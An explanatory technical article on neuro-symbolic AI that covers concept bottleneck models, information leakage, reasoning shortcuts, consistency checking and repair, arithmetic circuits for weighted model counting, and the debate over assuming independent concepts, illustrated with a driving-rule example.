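# Formal guarantees in neuro-symbolic systems: consistency, uncertain symbols, verification and their costs

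## What does a neuro-symbolic system add to a concept bottleneck model?

Neuro-symbolic artificial intelligence combines neural networks, which learn from data, with symbolic reasoning, which derives conclusions from explicit rules. In a typical design, a network turns a raw input such as a camera image into a short list of named properties, and a logical formula determines what follows from them. People often know some of the rules before training starts, and named properties let them write those rules down. For example, they can state a traffic law in terms of red lights and pedestrians, but could hardly state it in terms of pixels.

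Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, an overview of the field, work with a simplified driving task. A car receives dashcam images and must either stop or go, and the law requires it to stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light:

(pedestrian ∨ red light) ⇔ stop

"Pedestrian" and "red light" are concepts, which are named, discrete properties that a network predicts from the image and that appear in the rules. A symbolic state assigns a value to every concept. Two yes-or-no concepts give four states, of which three require "stop" and one ("no pedestrian, no red light") requires "go". A state and an action are consistent if together they satisfy the formula. A consistent state can still be false, since "no pedestrian, no red light, go" satisfies the formula even while somebody is crossing the road.

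### The concept bottleneck model

A model can use named concepts without rules. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes a design in which one network *g* maps the input to concepts and a second function *f*, the label head, maps the concepts to the final label, so the prediction is *f*(*g*(*x*)). Both parts learn from examples, so every training input needs labels for its concepts, known as concept supervision, as well as a label for the final answer.

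*g* and *f* can be trained separately, with *f* learning from the true concepts; one after the other, with *f* learning from the predictions of *g*; or jointly, with a weight λ that sets how much concept errors count relative to label errors. Koh and colleagues tried all three methods on knee x-rays, with ten clinical concepts such as bone spurs, and on photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 attributes such as wing colour. Accuracy suffered little, as the bottleneck models did slightly better than an ordinary network on the x-rays, and on the birds the joint version had an error of 19.9 per cent, compared with 17.5 per cent for the ordinary network.

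The design is attractive because a person can correct the concept values. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact can overwrite that value, and the head recomputes the grade. When Koh and colleagues simulated this with true concept values, correcting two of the ten concepts cut the typical error on the x-rays from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. But in a joint model with a very small λ, which had learned to fit the grade at the expense of the concepts, true values made the predictions slightly worse.

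If a concept bottleneck model rounds every concept to yes or no before passing it to the head (these are called hard concepts), the label depends only on those values. Two images with the same symbolic state therefore get the same label, whatever else they contain. This is a strong property for the car, because an engineer can feed all four states to the trained head and compare its outputs with the law. With 112 attributes there are about 5 × 10³³ states, too many to check one by one.

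Training does not guarantee, however, that the head follows the law. Suppose that pedestrians in the training images appear only at red lights. A head that has learned "stop if and only if there is a red light" is then right on every training image, but it sends the car forward when somebody crosses on green. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) construct a similar case with handwritten digits in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*. The task is to tell whether the sum of two digits is odd, and the training pairs include odd-then-even but never even-then-odd. A model can fit all the training data by reducing each digit to its parity (1 for odd, 0 for even) and subtracting the second value from the first, but it then fails on every even-then-odd pair.

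A concept bottleneck model's predictions can also break rules that link the concepts to one another. *Factor Graph-based Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) uses a concept bottleneck to produce explanations, then checks them for logical errors. It states that such explanations "rarely satisfy all the rules" even when nobody has tampered with the input. This remark is there to support a design choice and is not a measured rate, but it is what one would expect from networks trained without the rules.

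### Leakage

Most concept bottleneck models do not round. The head receives a probability or a raw score, and such a soft value has room for more than a yes or a no. The surplus is called leakage, and Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, gives definitions in terms of mutual information, *I*(*A*; *B*), which measures how much the value of *A* tells about the value of *B*. Write *C* for the true value of a concept, *Ĉ* for the model's internal value and *Y* for the label. Task leakage is present when

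*I*(*Ĉ*; *Y*) > *I*(*C*; *Y*),

that is, when the model's value carries more information about the label than the concept itself does. Inter-concept leakage is the same excess with another concept in the place of the label.

For example, the car's concepts might not include fallen trees, even though drivers in the training data stop for them. A jointly trained network can then output 0.3 for "pedestrian" when it detects a fallen tree and 0.02 when the road is clear. Both values round to "no pedestrian", so the concept accuracy is perfect, but the head learns to stop at anything above 0.25. If a passenger sees no pedestrian and corrects the 0.3 to 0, the car drives into the tree.

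*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces the problem to the training objective, which rewards each internal value for predicting its concept but doesn't penalise it for containing other information. In the worst case, a single value could encode the entire image and still meet the objective. Hard concepts do impose a bottleneck. In the experiments of *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), hard models leaked little, but they started from much lower accuracy than soft, jointly trained models and improved slowly while only a few concepts had been corrected. The soft models showed pronounced dips in accuracy partway through a series of corrections.

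Researchers disagree about whether all leakage is bad. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, so a model without leakage must either miss part of the task or do it badly. He argues that leakage can be benign under two conditions: the extra channel carries whatever the concepts lack, and the information about each concept stays in its own place. A few months later, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), including Espinosa Zarlenga, proved in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* that these conditions do not suffice, because a correction can increase the expected error by any amount even when the second condition holds exactly and the first holds arbitrarily closely.

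They also measured how often corrections do harm on the bird photographs, using models that had only 50 concepts and had already been trained to perform well once a person had corrected all of them. In 91.2 per cent of the random orders of correction, the model at some point did worse than before anyone intervened. An additional training penalty reduced this to 51.4 per cent. The average harm was small. The models also had an explicit side channel around the concepts, so the percentages do not carry over to a plain bottleneck. Still, they suggest that a person who supplies a true fact can make a model do worse.

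A low leakage score does not show that a model uses its concepts to predict the label. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), an ordinary concept bottleneck model scored 0.052 for task leakage and an energy-based variant scored 0.002. The variant scored lower because it predicts the label from the image without using its concepts.

### Fixed rules in place of a learned head

A neuro-symbolic predictor keeps the network that maps an image to probabilities over concepts, now called the concept extractor. It replaces the trained head with a reasoning layer that derives the output from the concepts using rules that people have written. Bortolotti and colleagues note that supplying the rules fixes the function that a concept bottleneck model would have to learn. For the car, that function is the table of four states, and the training images cannot change it. If the extractor detects a pedestrian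 at a green light, the car stops, even if no training image showed such a scene.

The fixed layer also removes the trainable head, which could learn to give concept scores a meaning other than the stated one. The fixed layer treats a score of 0.3 for "pedestrian" as a 30 per cent chance of a pedestrian, and it cannot learn to apply a threshold at 0.25 instead.

A neuro-symbolic system adds rules to a concept bottleneck model, but it usually also loses concept supervision. Concept labels are expensive, and Marconato and colleagues note that developers mostly train neuro-symbolic predictors on final labels only. The error on "stop" or "go" then passes back through the formula and adjusts the extractor, so the rules guide concept learning in place of the concept labels. This training rewards an extractor that outputs a high probability of "pedestrian" for every fallen tree, because the final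 label is right each time. Such an error is a reasoning shortcut, a wrong match between concepts and things that still yields correct, rule-abiding labels on the training distribution.

Four families of systems recur in this literature. Marconato and colleagues point out that all of them return an answer compatible with the logic when the extractor assigns all its probability to one symbolic state. The systems behave differently when the extractor is unsure, as in Marconato and colleagues' example of an image for which it gives 0.9 for "red light" and 0.2 for "pedestrian".

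Probabilistic logic systems, of which DeepProbLog is the best known, calculate the probability of a label by adding up the probabilities of all the symbolic states that lead to it. If the two concepts are independent, the three states that require "stop" have probabilities 0.72, 0.18 and 0.02, so the probability that the car should stop is 0.92. The system uses the same calculation during training and when making predictions.

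The semantic loss turns the rules into a training penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the extractor assigns to states consistent with the label. For the image above, the penalty is about 0.08 if the correct label is "stop" and about 2.5 if it is "go". After training, the network predicts the concepts and the label without the rules.

Logic Tensor Networks use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to a degree between 0 and 1, and "and", "or" and "not" are arithmetic operations on those degrees. Training pushes the degree to which the rules hold towards 1. The choice of arithmetic affects the result. In the Łukasiewicz version, which De Smet and De Raedt (2025) use as an illustration in *Defining Neurosymbolic AI*, joining two half-true statements with "or" gives a completely true statement, whereas the probability that at least one of two independent events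 occurs, when each has probability 0.5, is 0.75.

Abductive learning works backwards from the label. If the extractor finds neither a pedestrian nor a red light in an image labelled "stop", the system searches for the nearest symbolic state that would explain the label and trains the extractor on that state as if it were true. Here two states are equally near, one with a pedestrian and one with a red light, and the rule gives no reason to prefer either. The system doesn't need to convert the logic into smooth arithmetic, because no gradient has to pass through it.

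### Four guarantees under one name

"Guarantee" can refer to at least four different claims about such a system, and each needs its own argument.

- Consistency: the output, together with the concepts behind it, satisfies the rules. The car never combines "red light" with "go".
- Robustness: a small change to the input, such as slightly brighter pixels, leaves the conclusion as it was.
- Compliance with a specification, which is a precise statement of a property that someone wants to prove of the whole system. "The car never enters a crossing while a person is on it" is one, and it concerns speed, brakes and time as well as the network and the traffic rule.
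- Correct grounding: the concepts mean what their names say, so that "red light" is active when there is a red light and not otherwise.

*The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) places the assurances of such systems on a scale, ordered by how firmly each method imposes a requirement. The scale starts with networks trained without any requirements. It then moves to constraints during learning, which range from soft penalties to layers that give forbidden outputs zero probability, then to checks after training, and finally to networks with the requirement built into their architecture. The scale does not address what the requirement is about, so a system can rank high for consistency and provide no assurance about grounding.

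A system can easily have one of the four without another. A controller that outputs "go" for every image is perfectly robust but breaks the law whenever the light is red. Conversely, a few stickers on a traffic light might lower the extractor's value for "red light" from 0.9 to 0.1. The reasoning layer then derives "go" from "no red light, no pedestrian", which is fully consistent with the formula.

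Even consistency depends on the family of systems. DeepProbLog gives probability zero to any label that the rules exclude, while the semantic loss doesn't guarantee consistency on new images, because the network predicts without the rules. Marconato and colleagues say that Logic Tensor Networks ensure consistent outputs, but also that they may produce inconsistent ones. Which statement holds depends on the rules. These networks pick the most probable symbolic state and then the label that fits it best. Under the traffic rule, some label always fits. If the rules also forbid certain combinations of concepts, such as red and green at once, the most probable state may itself be forbidden, and then no label makes the output consistent.

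Grounding is the claim people are most inclined to take for granted, because in an ordinary program a variable called "red light" holds whatever the programmer put there. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) argues that rules or a bottleneck are not enough to tie a learned concept to its intended meaning. Several different assignments of meaning may satisfy all the constraints, and whether only one does needs its own formal check. In the driving task, more than one does. An extractor that swaps pedestrians and red lights satisfies the traffic rule on every image and always stops when it should. It would also pass a proof that the car stops whenever "pedestrian" is active. Marconato and colleagues then change the rules for an emergency, so that the car may drive through a red light if no pedestrian is on the street. With the two concepts swapped,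 the extractor labels a person on an otherwise clear road as a red light, and the car may proceed.

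## What does a consistency check establish, and what happens when it fails?

A consistency check determines whether the rules and the values the extractor produced can all be true together, without going back to the image. The amount of computation depends on how many of the values are already fixed.

### Rules, complete states and partial states

An engineer can check the rules without an image by testing whether at least one symbolic state satisfies them. For example, "no pedestrian, no red light, go" satisfies the driving rule. This is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete. Checking a proposed state is quick, but no known method quickly finds a satisfying state for every formula that has one. The search time of known methods can grow exponentially with the number of concepts.

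A complete state is much easier to check, because one only has to insert the values and evaluate the formula once, which takes time proportional to the formula's length. With "red light, no pedestrian, go", the left side of the driving rule is true and the right side ("stop") is false, so the state fails. But a reasoning layer that derives the action from the concepts never produces such a state. The check can find a violation only where the network also predicts the action, as it does after training with the semantic loss, or where rules link the concepts to one another, such as "a traffic light is not red and green at once".

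Sometimes part of the state is missing, as when glare hides the traffic light. If the extractor finds no pedestrian, the rule reduces to "red light ⇔ stop". The check then tests whether some value of the missing concept satisfies the reduced rule, which is again a satisfiability problem, with fewer unknowns. Both actions pass, since "go" is consistent with a light that is not red and "stop" with a red one. Passing therefore means only that the known values have not yet ruled the action out. Before driving on, the car needs the stronger result that no possible value of the light is consistent with "stop". If the extractor does find a pedestrian, no value is consistent with "go", and the car must stop whatever the light shows.

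Rules can be satisfiable and still conflict in a situation that matters. Suppose somebody adds the rule "at a green light, the car goes". The two rules are satisfiable together, because both hold when the light is green, there is no pedestrian and the car goes. But if there is a pedestrian at a green light, the car has no legal action, since stopping breaks the new rule and going breaks the old one. An engineer would find this conflict by checking the partial state "pedestrian, green light", but not by checking the rules alone.

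### How often networks break stated rules

*ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022) adds 243 requirements to an existing collection of 22 driving videos, each about eight minutes long. Boxes in the videos mark road users and traffic lights, and each box carries some of 41 labels for what the thing is, what it is doing and where it is. Most of the requirements (214) forbid a pair of labels on the same box, such as red and green for a traffic light. Most of the others limit an action to the agents that can perform it. For example, anything crossing the road must be a pedestrian or a cyclist. Two require every box to have an agent label and every agent except a traffic light to have a location label. The 41 labels allow about 2.2 trillion combinations, and the requirements permit 4,985,868 of them, or roughly one in 440,000.

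The researchers then trained six video models on the labels alone. Each model gives every label a score, and a label counts as predicted if its score exceeds a threshold. At every threshold they tried, from 0.1 to 0.9, more than 90 per cent of the predictions broke at least one requirement, rising to 99 per cent at 0.9. Most predictions broke about two. All six models sometimes labelled the same light both red and green. Higher accuracy did not ensure consistency, since one model that detected road events more accurately than another also broke the requirements more often. Adding the requirements to the training as a penalty often improved accuracy but never significantly reduced the number of predictions that broke a requirement.

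These failure rates are high partly because breaking even one of the 243 requirements counts as a failure. A prediction with no labels breaks exactly two, the ones that require an agent and a location, so many of the failures at a threshold of 0.9 probably come from missing labels rather than impossible combinations.

Lazzari, Presutti and Vergari (2026) report a newer measurement, on artificial data, in *To Neuro-Symbolic Classification and Beyond by Compiling Description Logic Ontologies*. Their rules form an ontology, a formal description of the kinds of things in a domain and the relations that may hold between them. An ordinary network had to classify two things, choosing from ten kinds, and name the relations between them, choosing from five. On four datasets with different patterns of noise, its predictions were consistent in 29, 31, 1 and 13 per cent of cases. When the researchers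 supplied the kinds and the network predicted only the relations, the share rose to between 77 and 79 per cent on the first two datasets. Violation rates thus depend heavily on how many linked values a network has to predict at once.

### Reject, raise an alarm or repair

The simplest response to a failed check is to discard the prediction. Chiatti and colleagues describe this for knowledge graphs, which are databases that store facts as links between things. Software proposes new links, and a later check removes those that violate the ontology, for instance by joining the wrong types of thing. A database can omit a doubtful link, but a car must still act, so rejecting a prediction means deferring to a driver or to a default action such as braking. Alternatively, the system can keep the prediction and raise an alarm, which suits a radiologist who will look at the image anyway. Neither response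 is practical if nine in ten predictions fail, because the car would brake, or the alarm would sound, almost all the time.

That leaves repair, in which the system replaces the failed prediction with a consistent one. Abductive learning does this during training, when the final answer is known. *Curriculum Abductive Learning* (2025) divides the procedure into two steps. Abduction collects every candidate that would explain the answer,

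𝕊 = {*z* | *z* ∧ *KB* ⊨ *y*},

that is, all concept values *z* that, together with the rules *KB*, imply the known answer *y*. Selection then takes the candidate that agrees best with the network's current probabilities.

Suppose a network reads two handwritten digits as 4 and 4, but their sum is known to be 9. Ten pairs add up to 9, from (0, 9) to (9, 0). Two of them, (4, 5) and (5, 4), change only one digit and are equally close to the prediction. The check proves that at least one digit is wrong, but not which one. Both could be wrong, for example if the true pair is (2, 7).

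The network's probabilities can decide between (5, 4) and (4, 5). If the network gives the first image 0.6 for "4" and 0.3 for "5", and the second image 0.9 for "4" and 0.05 for "5", then (5, 4) has probability 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 and (4, 5) has 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03. The repair is then (5, 4), but this choice relies on the confidence of the same network that made the mistake.

With longer inputs, most of the computation goes into finding which symbols may have been misread. *Tunneling Neural Perception and Logic Reasoning through Abductive Learning* (2018) describes an early system in which a poorly trained network might read an entire equation as "11111". The system replaced some of the symbols with blanks, as in "1_1_1", and searched for values that would make the equation valid. There are 2ⁿ ways to choose which of *n* symbols to blank out. *Efficient Rectification of Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning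 Inconsistencies by Abductive Reflection* (2024) identifies repeatedly choosing symbols and searching for valid values as the computational bottleneck of earlier abductive learning.

Repair also works on finished predictions when the correct answer is unknown, if the rules link the predicted labels to one another. Giunchiglia and colleagues tested this on their driving models. They proved that deciding whether a consistent prediction exists within a given number of changes is NP-complete, yet a modern solver took only about a millisecond per prediction. Making the fewest possible changes lowered the accuracy of all six models, by up to 0.4 points on a scale from 0 to 100. One likely reason is that this method doesn't use the network's confidence scores. If a light scores 0.9 for red and 0.6 for green, deleting either label counts as one change.

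The researchers then penalized each change more heavily the more reliable the network was on that label and the more confident it was in that case. This version never reduced accuracy, but it raised it by at most 0.2 points, even with the best of nine thresholds. For these models, repair made the predictions fully consistent but barely changed their accuracy.

In abductive learning a bad repair does more damage, because the network trains on it. When two digits must sum to 9, any two explanations differ in both digits. A network that has settled on (4, 5) cannot reach (5, 4) by changing one digit at a time, because (4, 4) and (5, 5) break the rule and the repair reverses the change. *Explanation Selection in Abductive Learning* (Gao and Jiang, 2026) proves a similar result for yes-or-no concepts and a simplified network, in a version of the method that averages over all explanations, weighted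 by probability. If every pair of explanations differs in at least two labels, and the network assigns more than half of its probability to states that satisfy the rules, then further training in sufficiently small steps never changes its labels, whether they are right or wrong. Gao and Jiang also found that two standard training algorithms, SGD and Adam, settled on different explanations of the same data. Even when only the true explanation satisfies all the rules, training can get stuck in a state that breaks some of them.

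### Checking learned rules before deployment

The checks described so far examine predictions, using rules that people wrote. A check can also examine the rules a model has learned, before anyone uses the model. *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning* (Debot, Giannini and colleagues, 2024) introduces the Concept-based Memory Reasoner, which makes this possible by changing the label head of a concept bottleneck model. The model learns a short rulebook for each label. Each rule lists concepts that must be present and concepts that must be absent, and the remaining concepts don't affect it. For each input, a neural selector picks one rule, and the label is true if the concepts satisfy that rule.

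Suppose the car has learned two rules for "stop": "pedestrian" and "red light and no pedestrian". Its possible behaviour is then a formula,

(*s*₁ ⊕ *s*₂) ∧ (stop ⇔ (*s*₁ ∧ pedestrian) ∨ (*s*₂ ∧ red light ∧ ¬pedestrian)),

where *s*₁ and *s*₂ record which rule the selector picked and ⊕ means that exactly one of them is true. To prove a property, a program looks for a state that satisfies this formula but breaks the property. If there is none, the property holds for every possible image, whichever rule the selector picks.

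"The car stops only if there is a pedestrian or a red light" passes this test. "The car stops whenever there is a pedestrian" does not, because a neural network selects which rule to apply, and it might pick the red-light rule for an image with a pedestrian but no red light. That rule would evaluate to false, and the car would go.

Debot and colleagues verified two "only if" properties. In a task of adding two digits, the model asserts a sum only if at most one digit concept is active for each image. In a task with photographs of celebrities and 12 concepts, the model predicts wavy hair only if it does not classify the person as bald, because every rule for wavy hair that can be true includes "not bald". Their program checked all the concept assignments, and there are only 4,096 for 12 concepts. For larger rulebooks, they suggest standard verification tools.

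The selector also lets information bypass the concepts. When the researchers removed the concepts for the digits 0 and 1, the model still added correctly in 94.7 per cent of cases, compared with 72.5 per cent for a bottleneck model with a neural head. It had learned the rule "there is a 3" for the sum 4, and the selector could pick this rule when the other digit was a 1. Debot and colleagues prove that with three trivial rules the selector can produce any label, regardless of the concepts. Verification would reveal such a rulebook, because no informative "only if" property can hold when a rule is always true. On restaurant reviews, the model learned an always-true rule for "negative", so no such property holds for its negative predictions. Tests on safety-critical tasks remain future work.

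### Compiling an ontology

The formulas above have a fixed list of concepts, whereas ontologies can describe any number of individuals. People usually write ontologies in a description logic, a family of languages less expressive than first-order logic but easier to compute with. Lazzari and colleagues use an example from music, in which artists and record labels are separate kinds and only artists can influence artists. If a network extracts from a biography the claim that the label Dischord Records influenced The Smiths, that claim is inconsistent with the ontology. Established reasoning programs detect this by searching for a contradiction.

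Lazzari and colleagues do most of the work in advance. They describe the permitted pairs of individuals: what the first one is, what the second one is, and which relations hold between them. They then turn this description into a propositional formula and compile it into a circuit, a graph of additions and multiplications that returns 1 for a consistent pair and 0 for an inconsistent one. (Given probabilities as inputs, the same graph can calculate how likely a prediction is to be consistent.)

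Graphics processors can evaluate many pairs at once. For an ontology with ten concepts and five relations, the circuit checked large collections of facts almost a thousand times faster than HermiT and Pellet, two established reasoners. Below 10,000 individuals, all three took less than a second. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison somewhat favors the circuit, because HermiT and Pellet also handle richer languages. The obstacle is compilation, because the formula grows exponentially with the size of the ontology. Some ontologies with no more than 25 concepts and 25 relations did not compile within ten minutes.

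### Consistency and truth

A system can almost always satisfy the rules and still be wrong most of the time. On the artificial data of Lazzari and colleagues, at least 99.8 per cent of DeepProbLog's predictions were consistent, but only 2 to 5 per cent were correct in every value. The ordinary network, which often broke the rules, got 6 to 31 per cent fully correct. A network whose final layer can output only consistent states got 22 to 50 per cent fully correct, so obeying the rules need not reduce accuracy, but at least half of its predictions still contained an error.

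Conversely, a failed check does not prove that the network's output is wrong. Giunchiglia and colleagues kept only requirements that all the human labels satisfied. They dropped "nothing moves towards the car and away from it at the same time" because some incorrect labels violated it. They also left out "pedestrians cross at crossings", because real pedestrians do not always do so. If they had included it, a network that correctly detected somebody crossing elsewhere would have failed the check, and a repair would have replaced a true prediction with a false one.

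## How does a system reason when it is unsure which concepts hold?

When a concept extractor is unsure, the reasoning layer has to turn its probabilities into the probability that a formula holds. DeepProbLog does this with a sum over symbolic states, which gave 0.92 for "stop" in the driving example. The general name for this sum is weighted model counting. For a formula *φ*, the weighted model count is

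WMC(*φ*) = Σ [ ∏ *p*(*v*) × ∏ (1 − *p*(*v*)) ].

The sum runs over the states that satisfy *φ*. The first product covers the concepts *v* that are true in the state, and the second covers those that are false.

### From rules to an arithmetic circuit

Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*, describe a driving system with two networks that receive the same dashcam image. One detects red lights and cars in front, and the other chooses between accelerating and braking. Two rules link their outputs:

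(red light ∨ car in front) ⇒ brake

accelerate ⇔ ¬brake

Because a network also predicts the action, the count here gives the probability that the two networks' outputs together satisfy the rules, not the probability that the car should brake.

Four yes-or-no concepts give 16 states, and five of them satisfy both rules. Braking without accelerating is fine in all four combinations of light and car, while accelerating without braking is fine only if there is neither a red light nor a car. Nobody needs a clever method for 16 states, but the number doubles with every concept, and counting is hard in general. Systems therefore compile the rules in advance, as Lazzari and colleagues did with their ontology, a step known as knowledge compilation. For the two rules, a compiler could produce

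(brake ∧ ¬accelerate) ∨ (¬brake ∧ accelerate ∧ ¬red light ∧ ¬car in front).

To get an arithmetic circuit, one replaces each AND with a multiplication, each OR with an addition and each negated concept with 1 − *x*. Writing *b*, *a*, *r* and *c* for the probabilities of brake, accelerate, red light and car, the result is

*b*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *b*) *a* (1 − *r*)(1 − *c*).

The same replacement gives wrong answers for most formulas. *Semantic Loss Functions for Neuro-Symbolic Structured Prediction* (Ahmed, Teso and colleagues, 2024) lists the structural properties that make it correct. One is determinism, meaning at most one input of any OR can be true at a time. "Red light or car in front" lacks this property because both can be true. If their probabilities are 0.6 and 0.8, addition gives 1.4. A compiler would rewrite the formula as "red light, or else no red light but a car", which gives 0.6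 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92.

Decomposability requires that the inputs of any AND share no concepts. If the safety rule is split into "a red light implies brake" and "a car in front implies brake", both parts contain brake. With brake at 0.7, the parts have probabilities of 0.82 and 0.76, and their product is 0.62. The correct probability that both hold is higher, at 0.724, because they depend on the same braking decision and so tend to hold or fail together.

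A circuit is smooth if, for each OR, all the inputs mention the same concepts. The circuit above isn't smooth, since its first branch leaves out the light and the car. The count is still correct because the probabilities of "red light" and "no red light" add up to 1, so a missing concept only contributes a factor of 1. Ahmed and colleagues therefore say that decomposability and determinism are necessary and sufficient for computing the count in time proportional to the size of the circuit. However, the circuit can be exponentially larger than the rules.

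The same circuit also provides the gradient that training uses to adjust the network. With probabilities of 0.3 for accelerate, 0.6 for red light and 0.8 for car, the derivative with respect to *b* is 0.7 − 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.676. Raising the probability of "brake" by 0.01 therefore raises the probability that the rules hold by about 0.007.

### One set of numbers, three answers

The example in Manginas and colleagues uses these same values, with brake at 0.7. If one treats the four concepts as independent, the circuit returns

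0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.497.

Most of the missing probability is unrelated to traffic conditions. The product assigns 0.21 to accelerating and braking at once, 0.21 to doing neither, and only 0.083 to states in which the car accelerates towards a red light or another car.

The action network, however, ends in a softmax, a final layer whose outputs always add up to 1. Its 0.3 and 0.7 are therefore the two sides of a single choice, and the impossible combinations never arise. The sum becomes

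0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.724.

The paper contains both versions. Its general formula multiplies every concept separately and, applied literally, gives 0.497. The polynomial that Manginas and colleagues read off their simplified circuit gives 0.724, which fits the network they built. The difference matters because they call a prediction robust only if this probability stays above 0.5 under every small change to the image. At 0.497, the example would fail that test even on the unchanged image.

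One could also keep the four separate probabilities, discard the impossible combinations afterwards and divide by the remaining probability, 0.58. This gives 0.857, because the division raises the probability of braking from 0.7 to 0.845. All three calculations are exact, but they rest on different assumptions about how the concepts depend on one another, and the rules and the four probabilities don't determine which assumption is correct.

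### The independence assumption

Most systems use the product, which means they assume

*p*(*c*₁, …, *c*ₙ | *x*) = *p*(*c*₁ | *x*) × … × *p*(*c*ₙ | *x*),

where *x* is the image. The network then has to output only *n* numbers, whereas an arbitrary distribution over *n* yes-or-no concepts needs 2ⁿ − 1.

The assumption allows concepts to be correlated across images, as a red light and a car stopped ahead often are. It requires only that, for a given image, any remaining uncertainty about one concept is independent of the uncertainty about another. If the image leaves no doubt about any concept, the assumption is trivially true.

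Multiplying the probabilities of individual concepts fails when the concepts depend on each other. Suppose glare hides the colours of a traffic light, but exactly one of its two lamps, red or green, must be lit. The sensible belief is 0.5 for each colour. Multiplying gives each of the four combinations a probability of 0.25, so half of the total probability is assigned to "both lit" and "neither lit", which are impossible.

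Neuro-symbolic systems still multiply the probabilities of individual concepts by default, which treats the concepts as independent, but neuro-symbolic inference does not require this. In De Smet and De Raedt's general definition, inference multiplies a logic function, which selects the states of interest, by a belief function, which weights them, and then aggregates the results. Weighted model counting is one case of this definition, and the belief function can take any form. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) accordingly lists "symbolic concepts must be independent" among the misconceptions about the field. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) nevertheless adopts the product of concept probabilities as standard practice.

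### Does independence harm learning?

Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024), in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, argue that the product does more than lose some detail, because it pushes training towards unfounded certainty. Their example is the rule that a traffic light is never red and green at once. With independent concepts, the semantic loss is

−log(1 − *p*(red) × *p*(green)),

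and it reaches its minimum of zero only if *p*(red) = 0 or *p*(green) = 0. The network must become certain that one particular lamp is off, although the rule gives no information about which.

For any rule, it can be proved that a distribution treating concepts as independent satisfies the rule with certainty exactly when it fixes the probabilities of some concepts at 0 or 1 and those values alone guarantee the rule. Logicians call such a partial assignment an implicant. If a car must stop for a pedestrian or a red light, then "pedestrian" and "red light" are each implicants for an image labelled "stop". When both concepts have probability 0.5, "stop" has probability 0.75, and training can raise this to 1 only by making the network certain of at least one of them.

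The shape of the loss also makes training harder. When the label is the sum of two digits, each pair with the right sum is a separate minimum, so the network can get stuck on a wrong pair, as in abductive learning. Van Krieken and colleagues prove that the loss is convex (with no such separate minima) only if the rule fixes the values of some concepts and ignores the rest. In that case, ordinary training on concept labels would be enough.

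One can get a reasonable belief by applying the rule afterwards, as in the calculation that gave 0.857. If red and green each have probability 0.5, discarding "both" leaves the three allowed states equally likely. Van Krieken and colleagues accept this but point out that training doesn't lead the network to these probabilities. The loss depends on the distribution before "both" is discarded, and at 0.5 and 0.5 it is still well above its minimum.

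Faronius and Dos Martires (2025), in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, attribute the bias to the training data, which in the earlier analysis included only examples that satisfy the rule. They rebuilt the traffic light from images of handwritten digits, where a 1 stands for a lit lamp and a 0 for a dark one, and included pairs of 1s labelled as violations. Two independent networks then learned to recognise the digits almost perfectly without any digit labels. When trained without the violations, the networks became biased and classified both lamps as dark regardless of the images.

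A network without the independence assumption, with one output for each of the four combinations, did worse. One of the three allowed outputs received most of the probability for every pair that obeyed the rule. An earlier theorem explains this for simple networks. If two outputs are equally acceptable, each training step increases the lead of the one already ahead, so the random starting values determine which one ends up ahead.

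Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues argue in reply, in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (2025), that this test was too easy. Only one combination breaks the rule, so each violation reveals both digits. The network learns from the violations what a 1 looks like and can work out the rest. The researchers changed the task to deciding whether two digits, each 0 or 1, are different. Each label then fits two combinations, and a network that reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0 still gets every label right. The independent model learned the labels in all 20 training runs, but in 11 it swapped the digits and was highly confident in the swapped reading.

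A model that treats the concepts as independent can't both predict the labels correctly and represent the doubt here. To represent the doubt, it would have to give each digit's two possible values a probability of 0.5. Each combination then gets 0.25, so the label "different" gets only 0.5 even when it is clearly correct. Van Krieken and colleagues prove that an independent model can do both only when the states it is unsure between agree on some concepts and include every combination of values for the rest. It can therefore represent "there is a red light, and perhaps also a pedestrian", but not "there is a red light or a pedestrian, but I can't tell which".

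They then compared independent models with joint and autoregressive ones. The joint model has one output per combination of digits, while the autoregressive model predicts the first digit and uses it to predict the second. They trained some versions with the semantic loss and others with a loss that rewards spreading probability evenly over all combinations that fit the label. The calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence in its concepts and its accuracy on them. All figures are percentages, and every model in the table got more than 99.7 per cent of the labels right.

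| Model and loss | Digit accuracy, traffic light | Calibration error, traffic light | Calibration error, "are the digits different?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, semantic | 99.9 | 0.2 | 55.0 |
| Joint, even spread | 75.7 | 0.8 | 6.6 |
| Autoregressive, semantic | 99.9 | 0.1 | 55.0 |
| Autoregressive, even spread | 88.8 | 15.0 | 10.2 |

Van Krieken and colleagues conclude that a well-designed autoregressive model can handle both tasks, but it does so only with a different loss for each. With the semantic loss, it is as overconfident on the second task as the independent model. With the other loss, it loses 11 points of digit accuracy on the first task, presumably because that loss rewards uncertainty even where the data would resolve it. Dropping the independence assumption lets a model express correlated uncertainty, but whether it learns to do so depends on the loss. Results in the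 2024 paper had already suggested this, since models free to choose any distribution still ended up close to the corners, where a single state has nearly all the probability.

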